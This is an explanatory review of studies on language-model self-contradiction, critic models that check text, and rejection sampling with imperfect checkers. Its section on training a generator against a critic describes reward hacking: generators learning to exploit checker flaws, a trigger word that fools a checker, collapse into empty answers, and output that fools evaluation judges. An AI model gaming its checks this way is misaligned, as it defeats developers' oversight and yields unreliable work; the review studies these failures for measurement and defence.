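Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for direct contradictions using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other. They asked 15 models each question ten times, instructing them to reason step by step. For one pair, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times, usually on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is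 south of the river, it answered no 126 times, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. At these rates, asking each question once would produce two no answers about 62% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as a failure only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.5% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs failed, but only 0.14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The measure captures only systematic contradictions. A model that answered by tossing a coin would contradict itself on half of all pairs, but its accuracy would be about the same on both questions, so its failure rate would be close to zero.

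The rate for GPT-4o-mini barely changed with temperature (13.1% at 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0), so randomness in word choice is not the main cause of these contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the model's lean towards yes or no from its internal state before the reasoning began. The model may then produce reasoning to support that answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two conversations. They say that a change in wording might instead change which facts the model recalls.

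In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) removed almost all chance from the test by setting the temperature to zero for all but one model. They wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet. A reformulation asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. It made few errors when a reformulation changed the wording without changing the logic, and many more when it added or moved a "not".

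Negation is only part of the explanation. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), models rated separately how likely a claim was to be true and how likely it was to be false. When the models were shown the evidence, the two ratings matched exactly in about three-quarters of 288 pairs for a Qwen and a Llama model. In every model tested, the "true" and "false" ratings disagreed more, on average, than the ratings for two paraphrases of the same question. An explicit "not" increased the mismatch for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma.

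What a model has already written in a conversation affects its later answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a model playing a party game reasoned about whether a certain player was the secret werewolf, then gave a probability. In the examples shown, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces of reasoning about the same situation. Two conversations that begin with identical words can therefore lead to different answers.

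A model's answers can differ without contradicting each other, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference and choose at random when forced to. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to exclude both explanations by using 175 short, clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no one person could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, held a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Even one incompatible answer in 20 meant that a model had not held a single position on that question. If the risk were the same for every question, a rate of 0.3% to 1.7% incompatible answers would produce these figures.

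### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model makes errors. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. If err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_iiv is its share of wrong labels in the test (for "is it valid"), then

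err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures how much training text and the model's own text differ in how often they score above the threshold. It is small if the model is well calibrated. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the training score.

The proof considers both ways a label can be wrong. Each error that the judge labels valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all errors get that label, the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the judge instead rejects a fifth of the valid training text because its probability is at most 1/|E|, about a fifth of a calibrated model's own writing must also fall at or below that threshold. The valid texts there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that writing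 must be errors. With 10% wrong labels, 100 errors for every valid text and a δ of 1%, the model must write errors at least 18% of the time.

The limit is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot infer a person's birthday if it is missing from the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

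The theorem lets any set of plausible texts count as errors, so it also applies to contradictory texts, but it is much less informative about them. It assumes flawless training data, and human text has flaws, though Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate. The limit also depends on how many contradictions are possible. If a story mentions a man's eye colour three times and there are ten colours, 10 combinations are consistent and 990 are not, so the ratio of consistent to contradictory combinations, |V|/|E|, is about 0.01. A pair of reversed yes-or-no questions has two consistent combinations of answers and two contradictory ones, so the ratio is 1 and the limit is useless.

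A more basic difference is that a contradiction within a text can be recognised from the text alone. A good enough reader can see that a text contradicts itself if it gives an only child a brother, but no reader can work out an unrecorded birthday. As err_iiv approaches zero, so does the limit. The limit therefore explains why a trigram model must contradict itself, but it does not make contradictions inevitable for a better model.

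False statements can still turn into contradictions when a model answers the same question several times independently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Two random guesses at a birthday have a 1 in 365 chance of matching. In a single biography, the model could have repeated its first guess, which would have made the text consistent but false. A model can avoid both faults by saying "I don't know" each time, which is why Kalai and colleagues consider such errors inevitable only for base models. But most of the popular tests they examined give no credit for that answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess.

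### Models that misjudge what they can write

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found many cases where models wrote well but did not judge well, which the theorem seems to rule out. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one of the models did better than people at writing an answer but worse at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. It also wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered a question about the story by saying they had sketched only one design.

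The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of judge. The judge in the theorem uses the model's probabilities directly and is tested on random errors, many of which may be easy to reject. In the experiments, the model had to answer a question in words, and the hard options were close to the truth. A model can therefore write few contradictions and still miss a subtle one when asked to check a text. GPT-4's scores are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how well current models judge, but the theorem does not guarantee that current models judge text as well as they write it.

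### What reasoning and better models change

Stronger models give more stable answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) put questions from the American law school entrance exam to models five times each. Small models gave the same answer all five times on 35% to 45% of questions, while leading models did so on 89% to 97%. On one official test of 77 questions, the leading models' few mistakes were the same in all five samples. Such models rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, but a majority vote among their answers can't correct a mistake they repeat every time.

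Reasoning helps when the model has the information but doesn't use it properly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. In the test with reversed questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 1.84% of pairs without extended reasoning and 0.04% with it. Gu and Chen found that reasoning had a more uneven effect.

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
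|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | 98.6% | 96.9% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4's total stayed the same, but its score on stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%, and its score on questions with words such as "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. On those questions, it started to answer "cannot be determined" when the answer was clear. A model that gave that answer to all five versions of a question would be wrong but consistent. The published counts allow at most five such cases among the 40 failures, so the model contradicted itself in at least 35.

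Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 made it slightly less consistent on the reversed questions. With the shorter limit, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the longer one it invented reasons for a yes or a no. It would be better for the model to look the fact up or admit that it doesn't know.

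Researchers disagree about whether models become more coherent as they improve. Graham and colleagues dispute a 2026 study by Hägele and others, which found that random variation makes up a growing share of models' errors as the models get larger and reason for longer. That share can grow even while contradictions become less common. If a model's total error rate falls from 40% to 5% and its rate of random errors falls from 10% to 3%, random errors rise from 25% to 60% of the total. Graham and colleagues report that, on the same data, most conventional measures of consistency improve as models become more capable. However, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that in a medical test, the more self-consistent of two models with equal benchmark scores tended to be more prone to mistakes.

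Further training can also make a model less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was 20 times, it described itself the same way each time. A version that other researchers had trained to write insecure computer code described five incompatible identities. Every narrowly trained version in the study was less consistent than the leading models, and training on examples with more reasoning only partly restored consistency. In a few trials with models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing ordinary material into the training data returned consistency to its original level.

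## Critic models that look for contradictions

Many contradictions are obvious when the two statements are placed together, so developers often use a language model, called a critic model, to compare them. The critic may be the same model that wrote the text, a related model from the same company, or an unrelated one, and the choice affects which contradictions it misses.

### Asking for the same fact twice

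Mündler, He and colleagues at ETH Zurich described an early version of the method in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023). They asked models for encyclopedia-style descriptions of people, places and events. One description, of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, says he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small program reduces the sentence to three parts: he, was born, and the date. The method then removes the date and asks the model to write the sentence again, filling the gap. This time ChatGPT gave 1960. Both sentences were wrong, because Freeman was born in 1957. A critic model reads the two sentences, explains whether they conflict and then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the critic rewrites the original without the disputed detail, leaving only that Freeman was born in the United States.

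The wording of each request affects the results. When the model was asked simply to continue the text, it often changed the subject, and only 5.1% of sentences led to a contradiction. Asking it to fill the gap in the text raised this to 17.7%. The critic found 65.4% of the contradictions when it had to answer yes or no immediately, and 83.2% when it explained its reasoning first.

The main test covered 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models, and human annotators decided which pairs of sentences conflicted. When asked again about the same detail, ChatGPT gave an incompatible account 17.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Such conflicts are a sign of guessing, but a reader would not see them in the descriptions, which never include the second version. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false.

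Looking facts up would not have settled 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, because the annotators found nothing on Wikipedia or elsewhere online that could confirm or refute the disputed detail. In a similar case, Llama 2 said a minor German prince was known for his conservative views, then said he was known for his liberal policies.

### What the rewriting removed

When ChatGPT was both generator and critic, 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions (its precision). It found 83.2% of the contradictions (its recall) and so missed 16.8%. If each sentence counts as one case, the false-alarm rate was about 3%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 83.7%, compared with about 80% for the other three generators.

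One round of rewriting removed 69.3% of the contradictions, and three rounds removed 75.8%. Mündler and colleagues then deleted every sentence that the critic still flagged, which brought the total removed to 89.5%. About a tenth of the contradictions remained, or roughly one for every five or six descriptions, because the critic had not flagged them.

The rewriting also made the text vaguer. A description of the Canadian politician Thomas Chapais lost his dates of birth and death. A description of the television series *Black Mirror* correctly said that it began on Channel 4 in 2011, but the second version wrongly named Netflix, and the rewritten sentence left out the debut. Mündler and colleagues report that the text kept all its informative facts, but they counted any sentence that caused no contradiction as informative, so a sentence could lose half its content without affecting the score.

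Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, and rewriting used 90 times as many. The method still compares only two versions of the same sentence, so it would not compare a birth date in the first sentence with an age in the last. It also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes in both versions.

### Newer critics

These results all come from 2023 models, and critics have since become much better at simple cases. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects on an imaginary map. The models had to work out how two objects were related or point out that the statements conflicted.

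| Model | Contradictory sets recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 58% |
| o1-mini (reasons first) | 91% |
| o4-mini (reasons first) | 99% |

Every set in this test was contradictory, so the scores don't show how often the models would object to a consistent one.

Critic models still miss many errors in long texts. The o4-mini model, which recognised nearly all of these sets, missed 45% of the errors planted in long stories. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested automated reviewers on 1,164 contradictions planted in copies of 257 research papers. They first mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another. The further a contradiction was from the paper's main claims, the less often the reviewers found it. A miss rate therefore depends on which contradictions the test contains, and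 a critic that detects a reversed conclusion may miss a changed detail in the experiment.

People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, which may have made them easier to find. Teo and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether each review had identified the contradiction. In a test, o3 recognised 86.8% of the correct detections, so a reviewer that found 60% of the contradictions would score about 52%.

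### Why a model overlooks its own mistakes

Suppose a story introduces a strict vegan who later enjoys a honey cake. A model that has not learned that vegans avoid honey may write that scene, and it will probably miss the contradiction as a critic. Models from the same family usually share training data and methods, so they are likely to share such gaps. Self-checking should work better when the contradiction arose because the generator happened to pick an unlikely word, since the model then has the information needed to detect the mistake.

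The ETH Zurich experiments contain an early sign of the problem. The table shows the share of contradictions that each critic missed.

| Text written by | ChatGPT as critic | GPT-4 as critic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 | 20.3% | 34.3% |

GPT-4's contradictions were subtler than ChatGPT's, and both critics missed more of them. When the critics moved from ChatGPT's text to GPT-4's, GPT-4's miss rate nearly doubled, while ChatGPT's rose only slightly. GPT-4 did almost as well as ChatGPT on ChatGPT's text, so its misses were not just due to a general tendency to flag too little.

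Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested for this effect directly, though with wrong answers rather than contradictions. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

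Having the models solve the problem again without seeing their first attempt did not help much, because they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the set of questions.

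Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the gain from checking by comparing the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted with the accuracy of all the generator's answers. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from a different family checked them. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

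Blind spots may not be the only reason self-checking adds so little. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in the study already checked their work while answering, in 96% and 73% of their outputs, so a second check had less to find. Older Llama and Qwen models did this in only 1% to 2% of outputs, and they gained somewhat more from a separate check.

Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall. Anyone can check a finished sudoku without solving it, but confirming a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. A reader can spot some contradictions from the text alone, such as two different birth dates in one biography. Others take outside knowledge, as with the honey cake, which is a contradiction only to a reader who knows that vegans don't eat honey.

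### How much a different critic helps

A critic model has to be good at finding errors, as well as different from the model it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, as the theory of shared blind spots predicts. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, marked almost every step correct, regardless of which model had written it.

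Capable models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

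The same is true of models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of contradictions, and a filter rejects any text that either of them flags. If m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss a contradiction with probability

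m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two critics each miss 20% of contradictions and their errors are independent, both will miss 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will miss 7.4%. The second critic is still useful, but nearly twice as many contradictions remain as would if the errors were independent. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were also correlated.

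A model can still usefully check its own text if the check gives it something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possible sources of help: disagreements between several drafts, a narrower task, evidence from outside the text, and checking procedures learned from past failures. The ETH Zurich method relies on disagreement between drafts, since the second sentence exposes a conflict that the original text does not show.

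Jin and colleagues redesigned the check along similar lines. The model produces a rival answer and works out which visible detail would distinguish it from the original. A fresh copy then examines that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer. A story checker could use this idea by asking when the ferry leaves in each scene separately and comparing the answers.

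### Missed errors and false alarms

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors made by the automated checkers that developers use in training. Most of the error rates come from checking mathematics rather than looking for contradictions, and many of the checkers were given the right answer for comparison. A critic that looks for contradictions in a story has no such answer, so these rates may not apply to it.

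Model-based checkers usually lean towards accepting answers. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A program with fixed rules accepted no wrong answers in the same test but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, which can happen when an answer is in an unexpected format. Exceptions include the mathematics checker AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Critics' judgements can also depend on features of a text unrelated to its correctness.

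A checker's miss rate also depends on the generator. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker without access to the right answers missed 32% of the errors when the generator was weak and 83% when it was strong. The stronger generator may still be the better choice, because it makes fewer errors.

The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. If critic models behave similarly on fiction, most of their false alarms will occur in the stories with the most complicated plots.

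### Training a generator against a critic

A developer can use the critic's judgments to train the generator instead of filtering finished text. The generator writes several drafts, the critic evaluates them, and training makes the accepted drafts more likely in future. The generator learns to write what the critic accepts, which can include contradictions the critic misses.

Suppose that, of 100 drafts, 60 are consistent, 30 contain contradictions that the critic catches, and 10 contain contradictions that it misses. The critic's miss rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Now suppose that training eliminates the drafts the critic rejects and leaves the rest in the same proportions. Contradictory drafts fall from 40% to about 14% of the output, but the critic's miss rate rises to 100%, so it detects none of the contradictions that remain.

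Random mistakes by the critic do less harm. If it accepts a contradictory draft with probability m and rejects a consistent one with probability f, then consistent drafts earn a reward more often by

J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − m − f

For the language model tested on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.5. If its mistakes were random, training would still push in the right direction, but with about half the force. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and the trained model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all verdicts were correct.

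A critic's mistakes are much more damaging when the generator can trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers deliberately made a checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. The model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. Checkers without a deliberate flaw have similar weaknesses. In one case, a weak model judged medical answers against a list of requirements. During training, the share of newly credited requirements that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%.

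A generator trained only to avoid contradictions can also succeed by writing less or being vague. In one mathematics study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge wrongly accepted. A contradiction critic would be correct to accept an empty story, because it contains no contradictions, so the training also has to reward length and detail.

### Whether critics can keep up

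One reply is that critics improve along with generators, and there is some evidence for this. Lu and colleagues found that training in reasoning made models better at checking answers from other model families, though worse at improving their own. In the medical study, a stronger judge did not show the rise in wrongly credited requirements.

In the most direct test covered by Gupta and Joshi, a judge was retrained on the kinds of output that had fooled it. The number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. But a new search found other ways to make the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

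Occasional help from a checker that makes no mistakes had similar limits. In the arithmetic experiment, consulting one at every tenth training step meant that the model stalled only temporarily instead of permanently. Preventing a complete collapse required consulting it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that fooled the faulty checker.

This evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. It still suggests that a developer should measure the critic's miss rate again after each round of training, using the generator's new text. A second model may not be independent enough to make that measurement. In a study of open-ended writing, generators trained against reasoning judges learned to produce text that also fooled the researchers' separate evaluation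 judge.

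## Drawing again until a checker accepts

A developer can use a checker to choose among a generator's drafts without retraining the generator. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the program generates drafts one at a time until the checker accepts one. Extra attempts raise the chance that some draft will pass without making the accepted draft more trustworthy.

### With a perfect checker

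Suppose that a share p of the generator's drafts are contradictory and that the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose also that the generator writes a particular consistent story with probability q. The program returns that story on the first draw with probability q, on the second with probability pq (because the first draft must have been contradictory), on the third with p²q, and so on, so the total probability of returning it is q / (1 − p).

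Drawing again until the checker accepts therefore eliminates contradictory stories and makes every consistent one more likely by the same factor. A consistent story that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely, so the accepted stories follow the generator's own distribution, restricted to consistent texts.

If a fraction p of drafts are contradictory, it takes 1 / (1 − p) drafts on average to get one accepted. That is 1.25 drafts if p is 20%, 10 if it is 90%, and 1,000 if it is 99.9%. Longer texts usually pass less often, so they need more drafts.

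### With a checker that makes mistakes

Let m be the checker's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. A draft is contradictory and passes with probability pm. It is consistent and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The contradictory share of the accepted texts is therefore

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 20% of drafts are contradictory, and the checker misses 45% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the consistent ones. The 45% matches the share of planted errors that the checker for long stories missed. The contradictory share of accepted texts is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.76), or 10.6%, roughly half the share among drafts. On a harder prompt, where 90% of drafts are contradictory, the contradictory share of texts accepted by the same checker is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.095), or 81%.

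The number of permitted draws does not appear in the formula, because each draw starts afresh and faces the same checker. What the extra draws change is how often the program returns anything at all. On the harder prompt, half of all drafts pass, which gives these results:

| Draws permitted | Consistent text | Contradictory text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 40.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 70.9% | 12.5% |
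| 10 | 19.0% | 80.9% | 0.1% |

With ten draws, the program almost always returns a story, but about four in five of those stories are contradictory, the same proportion as with one draw.

Only a better checker or a better generator can lower that share. To lower it to one in a thousand with the same false-alarm rate, the checker could miss only about 0.4% of contradictory texts on the easier prompt and 0.01% on the harder one.

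### Adding more checkers

The formula is easier to extend to several checkers when it is written in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a draft is contradictory are p / (1 − p). The filter multiplies them by m / (1 − f), which is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47, for the checker above. If five such checkers make independent mistakes and the program rejects any draft that one of them flags, it multiplies the odds by 0.47 five times. On the easier prompt, about 0.6% of accepted texts are then contradictory. The five checkers together also reject 23% of the consistent drafts.

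But checkers often miss the same contradictions. Suppose a tenth of contradictions escape every checker, perhaps because detecting them requires information that none of the checkers has. Then 2% of all drafts are contradictory and always pass. At most 80% are consistent and pass, so at least 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%, of the accepted texts are contradictory, however many checkers there are.

False alarms raise the figure. The next table assumes that each checker still misses 45% of contradictions, including the 10% that all of them miss, and that their other mistakes are independent.

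| Checkers | Contradictory share of accepted texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 6.5% |

After the fifth, each new checker discards more consistent drafts while catching almost no further contradictions, so the contradictory share goes up.

Language-model judges can miss many of the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to the MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

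Iyengar also tested a majority vote of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges. Compared with a single verdict, the vote raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A wrong answer that fools most judges is more likely to pass a majority vote than a single verdict. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of science questions. There the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 drafts per question it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

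Whether a vote helps depends on the ratio m / (1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. On MATH-500, the ratio rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. Rejecting a draft when any judge objects can't raise the miss rate, but it adds false alarms.

### An experiment with computer programs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how well rejection sampling works when the generator writes short computer programs. Programs are useful for this because researchers can test them much more thoroughly than the filter does.

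The exercises came from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. The checker was the few unit tests included with each exercise, which run the program on sample inputs and compare the output with the right answer. An accepted program counted as correct if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests from the extended collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Most models generated 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise.

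In one coding exercise, the task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote one that also cut off the decimals, so 2.5 would come back as 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Similarly, a contradiction checker that compares the dates in a story but not the places would miss contradictions about where events happened.

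Stroebl and colleagues describe a checker by its soundness, the share of wrong programs it rejects, and its completeness, the share of right programs it accepts. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, soundness was 0.75 and completeness was 1, so the tests had a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of zero. There were no false alarms partly because the researchers left out 14 exercises in which a program had passed the large test set but failed the small one.

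### Weak and strong generators

A larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when the generator was weak. This limits how much a weak model can gain from more attempts. If 70% of its accepted programs are correct and a strong model gets 80% right on the first try, the weak model can't catch up, even with unlimited attempts. Several models in the study couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

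The tests nevertheless missed a larger share of the strong models' errors than of the weak models'. When Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models, the original HumanEval tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

The strong model's accepted programs are still wrong less often because it makes fewer errors to begin with. If 90% of Vicuna's programs and 12% of GPT-4o's were wrong, the formula gives error rates of about 12% for Vicuna's accepted programs and 4% for GPT-4o's, using the measured miss rates and assuming no false alarms.

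When a checker gives a score instead of just accepting or rejecting, the developer can correct for part of this effect. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce.

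### Why later draws are less reliable

In the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, accepted programs were more often wrong when they came after many rejections. This is consistent with the formula, which describes a single prompt. Across many prompts, the easy ones get an accepted draft early and drop out, so later draws are mostly for hard ones.

The researchers' model of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the effect. It treats 58% of exercises as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. With a miss rate of 25% and no false alarms, 1,000 exercises would turn out as follows.

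| Attempt | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Wrong share of those accepted | Exercises left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 16% | 331 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 42% | 184 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 58% | 117 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 62% | 76 |

After four attempts, the number of right programs has risen from 559 to 688, and the number of wrong ones from 110 to 236. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a right program does good, the third attempt is already a net loss. If it does more than about five times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

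Stroebl and colleagues tested this with real programs, giving each right program a benefit of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0 to 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even though computing time carried no penalty. For some models, including the Code Llama family, accepted programs became less reliable only gradually, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty for errors was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

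Human experts found the same pattern in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted an answer. The experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the same kinds of answer reported only a quarter to half as many errors, so a second automated check would have missed much of the problem.

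If a coherence filter's checker rejects seven drafts of a story and accepts the eighth, that draft deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first try. The program could send it to a human editor or return nothing.

### Newer tests

Newer models solve almost all of the HumanEval exercises within a few attempts. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) also tried harder questions and varied the checker's error rates. They stored many answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, then simulated checkers that made random mistakes. The table shows the share of questions for which the program accepted a correct answer.

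| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | After 1,500 attempts in total | After 2,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| 8% | 15% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 63.1% | 63.1% |

When the miss rate was 25%, the last thousand attempts added nothing. By then the program had accepted an answer to almost every question, and many of those answers were wrong.

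In these runs, the program tried each question once, set aside those with an accepted answer, and repeated this with the rest. Meir and colleagues prove that, for a large pool of questions, this order gives the most right answers per attempt, as long as the checker's miss and false-alarm rates add up to less than one. The usual approach, staying with one question until an answer passes, was slower with the 25% miss rate but ended at the same 63.1%, so a better order reduces the number of attempts needed without raising the limit.

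Even a small checker error rate can greatly reduce accuracy when many prompts are hard. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions, and 20.9% of the answers were right. A perfect checker chose a right answer for 77.2% of the questions, which were all the questions with at least one right answer among the 32. Reversing a random 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered this figure to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%.

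With a tenth of the checker's verdicts reversed, applying the acceptance formula to the average error rate would predict about 70% right answers. The actual result was much lower, mainly because 23% of the questions had no right answer among the 32 drawn, so anything the checker accepted for those questions was wrong. A developer who knows only the average rate of contradictions in stories would likewise expect too much from the filter.

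Iyengar responds to these limits by measuring them in advance. The developer has people label a small sample of drafts, estimates the error rates from it, and uses those rates to choose how many drafts to draw and how strict to make the checker. On unseen tasks, the best version of this method came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

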